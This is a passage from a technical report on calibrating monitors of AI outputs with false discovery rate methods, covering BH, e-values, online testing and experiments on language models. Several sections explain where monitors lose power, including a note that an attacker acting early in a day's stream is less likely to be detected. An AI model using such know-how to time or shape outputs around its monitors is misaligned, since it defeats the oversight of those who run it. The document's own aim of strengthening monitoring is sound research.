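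### Localised calibration

Many differences between benign items are gradual and do not divide the traffic into clear groups. Localised calibration compares each item mainly with others that have similar features. *Conformal Novelty Detection via Data-enhanced Localization* (Wu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) describes a two-step version. The first step estimates how unusual each item's score is among similar items, giving more weight to closer matches. The second step uses this estimate as a new score and ranks it against the whole reference sample in the usual way. Because close matches are few, the first step also uses the unlabelled traffic, giving less weight to items that are likely harmful.

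The last step uses the whole reference sample, so the smallest possible p-value does not increase as it does with separate groups. The p-values are valid but lack the positive dependence that BH requires, so Wu and colleagues use a procedure similar to weighted conformalized selection. This procedure controls the FDR exactly if the features have the same distribution in the reference sample and the traffic. That guarantee does not cover drift, although the method still worked with some drift in their tests.

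They tested it on house prices, using the neighbourhood as the feature, and on hourly bike rentals, using the time of day. About a tenth of the bike records were artificial anomalies, and the target FDR was 20% in both tests. The table shows the results for one of their two scoring methods.

| Data | Method | Recall | FDR |
|---|---|---|---|
| House prices | Ordinary conformal p-values | 57% | 15% |
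| House prices | Earlier localised method | 62% | 17% |
| House prices | New method | 79% | 15% |
| Bike rentals | Ordinary conformal p-values | 26% | 15% |
| Bike rentals | Earlier localised method | 39% | 24% |
| Bike rentals | New method | 57% | 16% |

These are large gains, but the anomalies were far more common than harmful outputs are likely to be. For a monitor, the first step would have to distinguish a score reached by one in 1,000 similar benign items from one reached by one in 100,000, which is impossible with a few hundred close matches. The computation also grows with the square of the number of items, and a few hundred items already take up to 30 seconds. A developer with 10 million items would have to discard the low scores first or settle for a small number of broad groups.

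## Dependent interactions and continuous monitoring

The original proof for BH requires each benign p-value to be independent of all the others, but many interactions in real traffic are related. One customer sends thousands of requests built from the same template, a user's tenth message continues the ninth, and a company may run hundreds of copies of one agent on similar tasks. If the monitor gives a high score to one harmless interaction in such a group, it will probably give the others high scores too.

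### Positive dependence

BH still controls the FDR under this kind of dependence. Benjamini and Yekutieli's 2001 result, which also covers conformal p-values, limits the FDR to α × m₀/m if the p-values have positive regression dependence on the subset of benign items (PRDS). Roughly, this means that learning that a benign item looks less suspicious must not make the other items look more suspicious. *False discovery rate control with e-values* (Wang and Ramdas, 2020) defines PRDS formally using increasing sets. A set of possible p-value lists is increasing if any list in the set stays in it when any of the list's p-values rise. PRDS holds if, for every benign item and every increasing set, the probability that the list of p-values is in the set, given that the item's p-value is at most x, never falls as x rises.

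This condition holds for exact copies, for normally distributed scores with no negative correlations, and for conformal p-values computed from a shared reference sample. The condition can fail if the monitor compares items with one another. For example, when a judge ranks ten replies from most to least suspicious, one reply can move down only if another moves up.

Under arbitrary dependence, the upper bound on the FDR of BH grows by a factor of 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + ... + 1/m. For 10 million items this sum is about 16.7, so at a 10% target the bound is 167%, which guarantees nothing. The Benjamini-Yekutieli correction divides the target level by the same sum, so it runs BH at 0.006 instead of 0.1. In the running example with μ = 5, it flags about 505 harmful items and 3 benign ones, compared with 757 and 84 for ordinary BH.

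Wang and Ramdas note that the factor cannot be improved in general. But BH reaches the limit only if benign p-values cluster just below its successive cutoffs, and there is no reason to expect repeated prompts to produce that pattern. *Conformal calibration and look-elsewhere effect in anomaly detection for new-physics searches* keeps the correction as a fallback for cases where nobody has proved PRDS, such as overlapping windows of data. A monitor that reads an agent's run in overlapping chunks also lacks a proof of PRDS.

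### Good averages and bad days

Positive dependence preserves the FDR, which is an average, but the share of flags that are false can be much higher on individual days. Suppose the running example describes one day's traffic, and the benign items come in about 20,000 families of 500 identical copies, with every copy in a family getting the same score. PRDS holds, so the FDR is still 10%.

On about 77% of days, no benign family scores high enough to be flagged, and BH flags only harmful items, about 749 of them. On the other 23%, BH flags at least one whole benign family, and at least 39% of the flags are false. With families of 5,000 copies, at least 85% of the flags are false on about one day in nine, and none are false on the other days.

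The developer can avoid most of this by testing each family once. BH then tests about 21,000 items instead of 10 million and flags about 993 harmful items and 104 benign families. The false share now counts each family once, which makes sense if a reviewer needs to read each template only once. If the copies differ slightly, the developer should pick one at random from each family before scoring. Using the highest score in each family instead would require a separate benign distribution for family maximums, because the highest of 500 benign scores is usually high.

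### Bounds on the list at hand

Some methods limit the false discovery proportion itself, with a chosen confidence such as 90%. For the most flexible ones, the bound on the number of false discoveries must hold simultaneously for all subsets of the items with at least the chosen probability, as *Confidence envelopes for the false discoveries with heterogeneous data* (2026) formally states. Hemerik explains that people can then explore the data freely and choose a subset afterwards.

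Bonferroni gives a crude bound of this type under any dependence. With 90% confidence, no benign item has a p-value of 0.1/m or less. In the running example, about 270 items meet that cutoff, so any list that includes 50 of them contains at least 50 harmful items, however the reviewer chose it. For the 841 items BH flags, the bound allows up to 571 false flags (68%), although the actual number is about 84.

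Song, Jin and Candès (2026), in *Everywhere Valid Bounds on False Discovery Proportions in Conformal Inference*, get much tighter bounds by covering every threshold instead of every subset. They use the fact that the joint distribution of benign conformal p-values depends only on the sizes of the reference sample and the traffic. A computer can therefore simulate it without knowing anything about the scores. The method

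1. simulates many sets of benign p-values and counts how many fall at or below each cutoff,
2. finds a curve that stays above the whole set of counts in, say, 90% of the simulations, and
3. divides the curve by the actual number of flags at each cutoff.

The result limits the false share at all thresholds together, so the developer can look at the scores before choosing one.

The shape of the curve matters a great deal when harm is rare. With 10 million reference items, a curve that adds the same margin at every cutoff allows for about 4,800 extra false alarms. That is far more than the 841 outputs on the list, so the resulting bound is useless. Song and colleagues also use curves whose margin shrinks at small cutoffs. By a rough calculation, such a curve would bound the share of false alarms in BH's list at about 15%.

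This bound requires the benign traffic to be exchangeable with the reference sample. If the reference items are independent, the families of 500 copies violate that condition, and the bound would fail on 23% of days instead of 10%.

### E-values and e-BH

An e-value only has to average at most 1 for benign items. In the running example, the ratio of the harmful density to the benign density, exp(5s − 12.5), is an e-value. Its average over benign scores is exactly 1, because multiplying the benign density by the ratio gives the harmful density, which integrates to 1.

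The e-BH procedure is the e-value form of BH. With m items and a target of α, the limit for the k-th largest e-value is m/(αk). For ten items and a 10% target, the first five limits are 100, 50, 33.3, 25 and 20. If the five largest e-values are 120, 60, 30, 27 and 8, e-BH flags the top four items. It flags the third, even though 30 is below 33.3, because the fourth e-value is above its limit.

Wang and Ramdas prove that e-BH controls the FDR under any dependence. If e-BH flags R items, each has an e-value of at least m/(αR). Each false flag adds 1/R to the false discovery proportion, and 1/R is at most α/m times that item's e-value. Summing this bound over all m₀ benign items and taking the expected value shows that the FDR is at most αm₀/m. The proof doesn't need independence because the expected value of a sum equals the sum of the expected values even when the items are dependent.

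The next table shows the cost in the running example when the scores happen to be independent.

| Rule | Dependence allowed | Harmful items flagged | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|
| BH | Positive | 757 | 84 |
| Benjamini-Yekutieli | Any | 505 | 3 |
| e-BH, built for μ = 5 | Any | 528 | 4 |
| e-BH, built for μ = 3 | Any | 183 | fewer than 1 |

The e-values depend on a guess about the harmful scores, and a poor guess greatly reduces power. *Boosting e-BH via conditional calibration* (2024) also describes e-BH as conservative, with an FDR often far below its target. In *Reliable Behavior Discovery via False Discovery Rate Control* (2026), Madras, Wang and colleagues added e-BH to automated searches for model behaviours, and true discoveries fell by 36% on average. Wang and Ramdas show how to multiply the e-values by a boosting factor when the benign distribution is known. In the running example,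 the factor is about 13 under PRDS, which raises the number of harmful items found to 748, but BH is already valid under PRDS. Under arbitrary dependence, the factor is barely above 1.

E-values are better suited to combining related evidence. The average of several e-values is always an e-value, even if they are dependent. A developer can therefore average the e-values from all 50 turns of a conversation and test the conversation once. If one turn has an e-value of 10 million and the others are near zero, the conversation still has an e-value of about 200,000.

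E-values do not correct for a wrong benign distribution. If the benign standard deviation is 1.1 instead of 1, the average e-value of a benign item in the running example is 13.8, and the guaranteed limit on the FDR rises from 10% to 138%. About 7% of flags would actually be false, compared with 49% for BH, but only because e-BH sets such a high threshold.

### Choosing the level after seeing the data

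A developer who gets three flags at a 5% target may be tempted to try 10%. Ordinary FDR control doesn't allow this, because its guarantee covers a level fixed in advance. E-values make a different guarantee possible. Zhu and Simeone (2026), in *Beyond Fixed False Discovery Rates*, let the user choose from a series of lists, each with its own reported level, so that the average of

false discovery proportion / reported level

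is at most 1. With e-BH, the level for the top k items is m divided by k times the k-th largest e-value. In the running example, the developer could take 422 flags at a reported level of 3%, 532 at 10% or 609 at 21%. The true false shares are all below 2%. BH's list of 841 would get a level above 100%, so e-BH cannot vouch for it at all.

The average reported level can be well below the true FDR, although Zhu and Simeone describe it as approximately an upper bound. Vovk (2026), in *Tuning the false discovery rate in the closed eBH procedure*, gives an example with two items. In half of the runs, the user reports a level of 25% and half the flags are false. In the other runs, the user reports 2% and no flags are false. The ratio of the false discovery proportion to the reported level averages 1, but the proportion itself averages 25% and the reported level averages 13.5%. A developer who publishes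 such levels should not present their average as the monitor's error rate.

Vovk's algorithm uses a stronger version of e-BH to find the lowest valid level for every list length. Its running time grows with the square of the number of items, so 10 million items would take on the order of 100 trillion steps.

The same paper bounds how far the average daily false share can exceed its target over a long series, provided the developer fixes each day's level beforehand. With e-BH at 10% every day, the chance that the daily false share averages 15% or more over a year is at most about 2%. For a single month the bound is 73%, which gives little assurance. The result allows any dependence within a day, but benign e-values must have an expected value of at most 1 given everything that happened on earlier days. This condition fails, for example, when a harmless template that scored high yesterday returns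 today.

### Why daily BH does not control the pooled rate

Running BH separately each day controls each day's FDR, but not the proportion of false flags among all those collected over time. Suppose one day in 100 has a single unmistakable harmful item and the other 99 have none. At a 10% target, each harmless day produces about 0.12 false flags on average. After 100 days there are about 12 false flags and one correct one, so more than 90% of the flags are false even though the FDR was controlled at 10% each day. If every day resembles the running example, with hundreds of detectable harmful items, the overall proportion of false flags stays close to 10%.

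### Testing items one at a time

Online FDR methods decide on each item as it arrives and control the FDR over the whole stream. *Online multiple hypothesis testing* (Robertson, Wason and Ramdas, 2022) reviews them. Most use an error budget called alpha-wealth. Each test uses some of the budget, and each flag restores some, because a longer list of flagged items can contain more false alarms without exceeding the target share.

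LORD++ starts with a budget w₀, which is less than α. The first flag adds α − w₀ to the budget, and every later flag adds α. The first flag adds less because the denominator of the FDP is 1 whether there is one flag or none. LORD++ divides w₀ and each addition among future tests in fixed proportions γ₁, γ₂, γ₃, ..., which add up to 1.

Here is an example with α = 0.1, w₀ = 0.05 and proportions of 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and so on.

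| Item | Limit | p-value | Flagged? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.025 | 0.30 | no |
| 2 | 0.0125 | 0.004 | yes |
| 3 | 0.031 | 0.20 | no |
| 4 | 0.016 | 0.01 | yes |
| 5 | 0.058 | 0.60 | no |

The limit for item 5 is the sum of 1/32 of the initial budget, 1/8 of the budget added by the first flag and 1/2 of the budget added by the second. The five limits add up to 0.142, the expected number of false alarms if all the items are benign. Dividing that by the number of flags, two, gives an estimate that 7.1% of flags are false. LORD++ always keeps this estimate at or below α.

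SAFFRON uses less of its error budget than LORD by estimating how many of the tested items are benign. *SAFFRON* (2018) points out that LORD overestimates false alarms when many items are real effects, because it counts the budget used to test those items as a risk of false alarms. SAFFRON deducts nothing for items with p-values below a cutoff such as 0.5, and deducts more than LORD does for the rest.

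Robertson and colleagues compared the methods on 172,328 tests of genetic effects in mice. BH made 12,907 discoveries, SAFFRON 14,268 and LORD++ 8,517. A simple method that never regains error budget after a discovery made 795. BH flagged about 7% of these tests, so discoveries were frequent enough to keep replenishing the online methods' error budget. According to the review, adapting to the share of benign items helps when perhaps 10% or 20% of the items are real effects. When harm is rare, adapting improves the online methods very little, and the same is true of BH.

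### Long benign stretches

When flags are rare, the budget shrinks, a problem that Robertson and colleagues call alpha-death. If nearly all of the remaining budget comes from one earlier flag and the method uses the review's default proportions, a harmful item with μ = 5 has about a 52% chance of detection after 10,000 benign items and about an 11% chance after 10 million.

If the developer knows that there will be 10 million items that day, LORD++ can use equal proportions instead. After the first flag, the limit is α/m times the number of flags so far, much like the limit in BH. In the running example, this version flags about 650 harmful items and 30 benign ones, which is good for a method that cannot look ahead. But the chance of detection rises from about 23% for the first harmful item of the day to about 74% for the last, so an attacker is more likely to avoid detection by acting early.

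The opposite problem, piggybacking, occurs when many correct flags build up a large error budget, which the method later uses to flag outputs on weak evidence. The overall FDR stays within its target even though most recent flags are false. Robertson and colleagues describe a version of the FDR that gives less weight to flags as they age, and methods that control it for independent p-values. They also describe pausing the tests to recover from alpha-death.

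Dependence is harder to handle in a stream. The standard proofs that LORD++ and SAFFRON control the FDR require independent benign p-values. Under the weaker condition that each benign p-value is valid given past decisions, the two methods control only the marginal FDR, the expected number of false alarms divided by the expected number of flags. *Online False Discovery Rate Control for LORD & SAFFRON* (2021) extends the FDR guarantee to positive dependence among nearby tests. This could cover dependence between successive turns in a conversation, but probably not between outputs from a template that returns every day.

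### Reusing a reference sample in a stream

Conformal p-values create a further difficulty because they all use the same reference sample. If that sample contains too few high scores, past decisions can be evidence of this, and the next benign p-value is then no longer valid given those decisions. *Feedback-Enhanced Online Multiple Testing with Applications to Conformal Selection* (Lu, Huo and colleagues, 2025) solves this by adding each benign item to the reference sample after its test, which makes the benign p-values independent. The paper proves control of the marginal FDR for a cautious version of the method, but control of the ordinary FDR remains an open problem.

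Their result requires someone to reveal the true label of every item immediately. A monitoring team usually learns the labels of only the flagged items, often days later. If the team added only the flagged items that proved benign, the reference sample would fill up with unusually high scores and the monitor would lose recall. Lu and colleagues also return the budget used on items that later prove harmful, but they note that this recovers little when harmful items are rare. *TRACE-C* (2026), which ranks anomalies in data from computer systems, also uses a growing reference sample and explicitly claims no FDR guarantee for it.

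E-values don't require independence here either. *Online Selective Conformal Prediction with Asymmetric Rules* (2026) describes how the e-LOND method controls the FDR in a stream with one fixed reference sample. E-LOND flags an item if its e-value is at least 1/(αγ(R + 1)), where γ is that test's share of the budget and R is the number of flags so far. With equal shares and density-ratio e-values, it would flag about 410 harmful items in the running example.

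Rank-based evidence makes the first flag very hard to make. BH can flag 757 harmful items together because they all have small p-values, but an online method's first flag depends on that item's evidence alone. With equal shares over 10 million items, e-LOND's first flag needs a p-value of one in 100 million, which requires about 100 million reference items. LORD++ with the default proportions starts with a higher limit, but with a million reference items and w₀ = 0.05, that limit falls below the smallest possible p-value after about 1,900 items without a flag, and it can never flag anything after that.

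Small batches are a better choice if the developer can wait a little. Half-hour batches, matching the delay OpenAI reported for its coding agents, would each contain about 208,000 items, about 21 of them harmful. The base rate is unchanged, so BH uses about the same threshold as before and flags about 16 harmful items and two benign ones per batch. The minimum reference sample is still about 132,000 items. But on days with no harmful items, 48 separate runs produce about six false flags instead of 0.12. Robertson and colleagues describe batch versions of BH that share one error budget across the stream. For independent p-values, these control the FDR within each batch and over the whole sequence, and they make more discoveries than methods that test one item at a time.

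## What has been tested on language models

Much of the evidence comes from simulations and from data on genes, galaxies and bike rentals. Researchers have also applied false discovery rate control and related methods to language models, but no published experiment appears to have run BH on individual outputs at a base rate near one in 10,000. The language model studies mostly use data in which the cases to be found are common, and several test something other than individual outputs.

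### Flagging or certifying items in a batch

The experiment by Lee and colleagues on ordinary and malicious prompts comes closest to the monitoring problem. Its reference sample contains benign prompts, and its procedure controls the FDR over the whole batch. It tests prompts instead of replies, but the mathematics is the same.

Scale is a bigger difference. Lee and colleagues designed their method to work with small reference samples, because labelled data for language models is expensive. By the earlier rule of thumb, a procedure with 1,000 reference prompts and a 10% target cannot flag anything unless it flags about 1% of the traffic. In the running example that is 100,000 items, of which at most 1,000 are harmful.

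*A Statistical Framework for Training Data Auditing of Large Language Models* (2026) also applies BH to conformal p-values, but it tests individual documents, and a discovery is a document flagged as part of a model's training data. The reference sample is documents from outside that data. The guarantee could fail if these differ from the tested documents in some other way, such as being newer.

Other studies look for outputs that people can trust. Gui, Jin and Ren (2024), in *Conformal Alignment*, train a small predictor to estimate whether an output is correct. The null hypothesis is that the output is wrong, and its p-value is

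p = (1 + number of wrong calibration outputs with a predicted score at least as high) / (n + 1),

where n counts all calibration outputs, right and wrong. BH then chooses which outputs to certify, and people can check the rest.

Because the p-value's denominator includes the correct outputs, the p-value already accounts for the share of outputs that are wrong, and the FDR is close to α instead of α × m₀/m. *Provable Selective Auto-labeling with Reliability Guarantees* (2025), which selects machine-made labels that are probably right, calibrates only on mislabelled examples, which gives a stronger guarantee for each p-value. The two versions would be practically the same for a monitor, where the null hypothesis is true for 99.99% of items.

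Gui and colleagues tested their method on batches of 500 trivia questions, counting an answer as correct if its wording overlapped enough with a reference answer. Llama-2-13B-chat got about a quarter of the answers wrong, and the method certified about half of the correct ones with a 5% FDR target. OPT-13B, an older model, got about half wrong, and the method certified almost none at the same target. Averaged over 500 repetitions, the FDR stayed within its target for both models. Certifying answers whenever the model's own confidence was at least 1 − α did not control the FDR, because the models were overconfident. A few hundred labelled examples were enough for both the trivia questions and computer-written reports on chest X-rays.

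Later work extends this to streams. *Online Conformal Selection with Accept-to-Reject Changes* (2025) used 400 questions for training the predictor, 400 for calibration and 200 for testing. The average false discovery proportion stayed below every target at every point in the stream. Lu and colleagues apply their feedback method to the same task, updating the calibration sample as each output's true status becomes known.

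*Stability-Compensated Threshold Calibration for Selection-Conditioned Risk Control in Large Language Models* (2026) controls a slightly different quantity, the expected number of wrong answers accepted divided by the expected number accepted. This is the same kind of ratio as the marginal FDR, and matches what reviewers experience over a long period more closely than the ordinary FDR does.

Certifying outputs could also be useful for monitoring if the target is much stricter than usual. If one output in 10,000 is harmful, a developer who certifies everything already has a false share of 0.01%. In the running example with μ = 5 and known score distributions, allowing at most one harmful output per 100,000 certified means holding back about 900 harmful outputs and 1,000 benign ones for review. Unlike the FDR of a list of flags, this target limits how much harm gets through. But the developer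 would need at least 100,000 calibration outputs with reliable labels to get p-values small enough for this target. At five minutes each, labelling them would take more than 8,000 hours.

### Limiting false alarms for each item

Several studies limit the chance that a benign item raises an alarm, but don't control the share of alarms that are false. In an example from *A Gentle Introduction to Conformal Prediction and Distribution-Free Uncertainty Quantification* (2021), a classifier calibrated to flag at most 10% of harmless online comments catches 70% of toxic ones. At the same rates, a classifier in the running example would make 700 correct flags and raise about 999,900 false alarms.

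*Principled Detection of Hallucinations in Large Language Models via Multiple Testing* (Li, Magesh and Veeravalli, 2025) applies a version of BH, but to several scores for a single prompt. The method generates 20 answers to the prompt and calculates four scores that measure how much the answers disagree. Each score gets a conformal p-value from a calibration sample of prompts that the model answers correctly. The four p-values are sorted from smallest to largest, and the detector raises an alarm if any of them is within its limit. Because the scores are dependent, the limits include the Benjamini-Yekutieli correction, which for four scores divides α by about 2.08. For α = 0.1, the limits are about 0.012, 0.024, 0.036 and 0.048, before a small further reduction to allow for the random choice of calibration prompts. Under these limits, p-values of 0.020, 0.022, 0.3 and 0.6 raise an alarm because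 the second is below 0.024.

If the model answers the prompt correctly, all four null hypotheses are true, so the FDR within that prompt equals the probability of an alarm. The procedure therefore limits the false-alarm rate per prompt to 10%, but not the share of flagged prompts that are false alarms.

The next table shows how many hallucination-prone prompts the detector caught at a 10% false-alarm rate, compared with the best and worst of the four individual scores.

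| Data set | Model | Worst single score | Best single score | Combined |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CoQA | Llama-2-13B | 57% | 71% | 71% |
| CoQA | Mistral-7B | 40% | 61% | 57% |
| CoQA | Llama-3.1-8B | 51% | 68% | 65% |
| CoQA | DeepSeek-v2-Lite | 55% | 73% | 68% |
| TriviaQA | Llama-2-13B | 30% | 85% | 86% |
| TriviaQA | Mistral-7B | 45% | 85% | 82% |
| TriviaQA | Llama-3.1-8B | 57% | 87% | 88% |
| TriviaQA | DeepSeek-v2-Lite | 45% | 90% | 91% |

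The main benefit of combining the scores is that the developer doesn't need to know in advance which one will work. These results do not test the guarantee, because Li and colleagues adjusted the limits empirically to reach the 10% rate and used 1,000 calibration prompts, fewer than the theory requires. More than half of the prompts in each data set also counted as hallucination-prone.

A developer could adapt this detector to a large stream of prompts by taking the smallest α at which it would flag each prompt as that prompt's p-value, then applying BH to the p-values. With 1,000 calibration prompts, though, no p-value could be below about 0.002.

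*Online Safety Monitoring for LLMs* deals with a different kind of repetition, in which a monitor checks the same output many times while the model is still writing it. An outside model gives a safety score at each step, and the monitor raises an alarm the first time the score falls below a threshold. To set the threshold, the researchers use a sample of labelled outputs and count how many safe ones would have raised an alarm at any step. They choose the highest threshold at which

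(1 + number of safe outputs with an alarm) / (number of safe outputs + 1)

is at most the allowed false-alarm rate. This amounts to calculating a conformal p-value from the lowest safety score in each output, so checking a longer output more often does not break the guarantee. A stricter version keeps the false-alarm rate within its limit for all but a chosen share of possible calibration samples.

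The monitor was tested on step-by-step solutions to mathematics problems and on two collections of harmful interactions. Claude Haiku 4.5 solved 90% of the mathematics problems and Mistral-7B solved 26%. The simple threshold stayed within its false-alarm limit and usually caught wrong solutions about halfway through. A more complex method based on e-values found errors about as well but took longer, and one version exceeded false-alarm limits of 5% and 10% on Mistral's solutions.

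The quality of the safety score mattered more than the choice of method. On FineHarm's single-turn interactions, a detector trained on similar data caught nearly all harmful outputs. On multi-turn conversations from Anthropic's red-teaming data, a monitor using Llama Guard never caught as many as 80% of the harmful ones. In the mathematics test, the researchers replaced the outside model with the writing model's own word probabilities, which take almost no computation to use. At a false-alarm rate of about 30%, this cut the share of wrong solutions caught from over 90% to about 50%.

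To control the FDR across many agent runs, a developer could score each run by its lowest safety score and apply BH. But BH needs the scores of the whole batch, so this method could not stop a harmful run partway through.

A test can flag too many acceptable cases when its null distribution describes the wrong group, as a study of student essays shows. Some AI models can add a watermark, a hidden statistical pattern, to the text they write, and a detector can then calculate a p-value for the hypothesis that a person wrote the whole text. In *Watermark in the Classroom*, Xie, Chen and colleagues (2025) simulated a course that allows students to correct their grammar with AI. The p-value was below 0.05 for 4% of the purely human essays and 25.5% of the essays with permitted corrections. The p-values were right for the hypothesis that a person wrote the whole essay, but the teacher wanted to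 know whether a student had broken the rules.

Xie and colleagues recalibrated the detector on essays with permitted corrections, and the false-alarm rate fell to 4.7%. They also found that AI changed more of the text in essays by non-native speakers, which left a stronger watermark. Using the same threshold for all students would therefore lead to more false accusations against non-native speakers, much as most false alarms in a single BH run fall on people who ask harmless security questions.

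### Testing statements about a model's behaviour

Madras and colleagues at Google DeepMind control the FDR over general statements about a model. One example null hypothesis is that at most 20% of a model's summaries of famous novels are longer than 100 words. A discovery is a statement that the model has the behaviour, so a false discovery is a wrong claim about the model rather than a flagged harmless output.

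They first tested five existing ways of using language models to search for behaviours, ranging from asking the target model about itself to running an agent that keeps a research log. The tasks included finding dishes for which a model writes longer recipes in French than in English, and finding situations in which an image generator draws too many cats of one colour. Such tasks have no list of correct answers, so they retested each finding with 100 new queries and estimated the FDR from the resulting p-values. Averaged across tasks, the estimated FDR was between 40% and 95%.

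Madras and colleagues then added e-BH, using half of the query budget to find candidate statements and the other half to test them on fresh outputs. With a 10% target, the average FDR was 2% or less for each method on the text tasks and between 7% and 19% on the image tasks. They suggest that some of the excess came from statements that were too vague to test properly. Adding e-BH also led to the 36% drop in true discoveries mentioned earlier.

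Part of the loss occurs because e-BH requires the developer to fix the maximum number of statements before the search starts. If the developer allows for 100 statements but the search tests only 40, every e-value has to be 2.5 times as large as it would with a maximum of 40. Using the actual number afterwards could break the guarantee, because an agent that gets misleadingly strong evidence for a false statement might stop searching. That would keep the number low, which would lower the threshold and make the false statement easier to accept.

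Their new method, DISCO, uses the actual number but restricts what the search agent can see. In the main version, the agent learns only which broad range each statement's e-value is in. It also stops testing a statement when the e-value reaches a cap, set at 50 in the experiments with real models, or after three rounds. Given those ranges, the number of statements tested reveals nothing more about the exact e-values. Madras and colleagues prove that

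FDR ≤ α × E + K × P,

where E is the largest average e-value, over the permitted numbers of rounds, of a false statement that has stayed below the cap. P is the probability that a false statement ever reaches the cap, and K is the maximum number of statements. The developer then lowers α to bring the whole bound down to the target. If E is well below 1, it may even be possible to raise α.

The next table gives average results per run with a 10% target for the methods that use one.

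| Method | True discoveries, text | FDR, text | True discoveries, images | FDR, images |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agent with research log | 4.0 | 27% | 3.5 | 53% |
| The same agent with e-BH | 3.0 | 2% | 2.4 | 10% |
| Adaptive search, e-BH with a fixed maximum | 4.4 | 1% | 4.1 | 0% |
| DISCO | 7.1 | 0% | 6.9 | 1% |
| Adaptive search, each statement tested separately | 7.9 | 1% | 5.9 | 1% |

The fairest comparison is with the method in the third row, which uses a similar adaptive search but fixes the maximum number beforehand. DISCO made 60% to 70% more true discoveries than that method. Testing each statement separately, shown in the last row, did about as well as DISCO without any FDR guarantee, which challenges the case for FDR control. But in simulations where real behaviours were sparse, separate testing exceeded its target error rate and DISCO did not. Harmful outputs are also sparse,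 so the simulations are probably the better guide for a monitor.

DISCO requires a known null distribution, because the developer calculates E and P by simulating the p-values of false statements. This requirement is reasonable when a statement specifies a rate such as 20%, because probability theory then gives the distribution of the counts, and adding some randomness makes the p-values exactly uniform. No such formula exists for the scores of harmless outputs, so DISCO does not solve the main problem of a monitor.

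*Automatically Finding and Validating Unexpected Side-Effects of Interventions on Language Models* (Pope, Thibodeau and colleagues, 2026) also avoids this problem. The method compares a model before and after a change, such as extra training. One language model reads pairs of responses to related prompts and proposes a difference between the two versions. A second model scores how well new responses match the proposed difference, without being told which version wrote them. A rank test on the scores gives a p-value, and BH with a 5% false discovery rate target selects which proposed differences to report. The test needs no outside reference sample because its null hypothesis is that the scores do not separate the two versions.

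The table shows how many hypotheses passed, averaged over three runs.

| Change to the model | Personality prompts (135 hypotheses) | BOLD prompts (50) | TruthfulQA prompts (15) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training on another model's reasoning | 108 | 25 | 13 |
| Editing ten facts | 41 | 37 | 13 |
| Removing knowledge of Harry Potter | 0 | 10 | 1 |

After ten edits, including one about the capital of Albania, the model's output often shifted to unrelated political content about Albania, Belarus or the USSR. A standard test based on yes-or-no answers had found almost no change in the model's behaviour.

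A hypothesis that passes helps tell the two versions apart but may not accurately describe the change. Pope and colleagues checked this by instructing a model to adopt a known personality trait. Almost all the hypotheses passed, but only about 65% of the prompt groups produced one that identified the trait. Pope and colleagues recommend the method for audits after a change, not for real-time monitoring, and warn that it can miss rare failures because it examines typical responses.

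### Why rare harm is hard to test

*Calibrated Predictive Lower Bounds on Time-to-Unsafe-Sampling in LLMs* (2025) notes that a well-trained model may give an unsafe response to a particular prompt only about once in a million attempts. At that rate, a test set of 500 outputs would have a 0.05% chance of containing an unsafe response. Researchers therefore use data sets in which failures are common, or collect failures separately and mix them in.

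The FDR results of these studies should apply to rare harm better than the recall results, because the conformal guarantee holds at any base rate. But the trivia experiments split one data set at random into calibration and test items, which makes the two exchangeable by design. They confirm that the theorem holds when its main condition is met, but provide little evidence about whether last month's benign traffic is exchangeable with today's. The essay study is more informative on this point because it deliberately used the wrong null distribution. The recall figures and the advice that a few hundred labelled examples are enough do not apply to rare harm, because both depend on having many cases to find.

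A company with a working monitor could run a more realistic test at moderate cost. It could add 100 known harmful outputs to a day's traffic of 10 million items, calibrate on a million or more earlier items after checking the highest-scoring ones, and run BH with a 10% target. If the traffic resembled the running example, people could review every flag in about 75 hours and measure the false share directly. The planted outputs would give an estimate of recall with a standard error of about four percentage points. Planting many more would raise the base rate and loosen the BH limit, which would make the monitor look better than it is. Estimating the FDR would take several days of such tests, because each day gives only one false discovery proportion.
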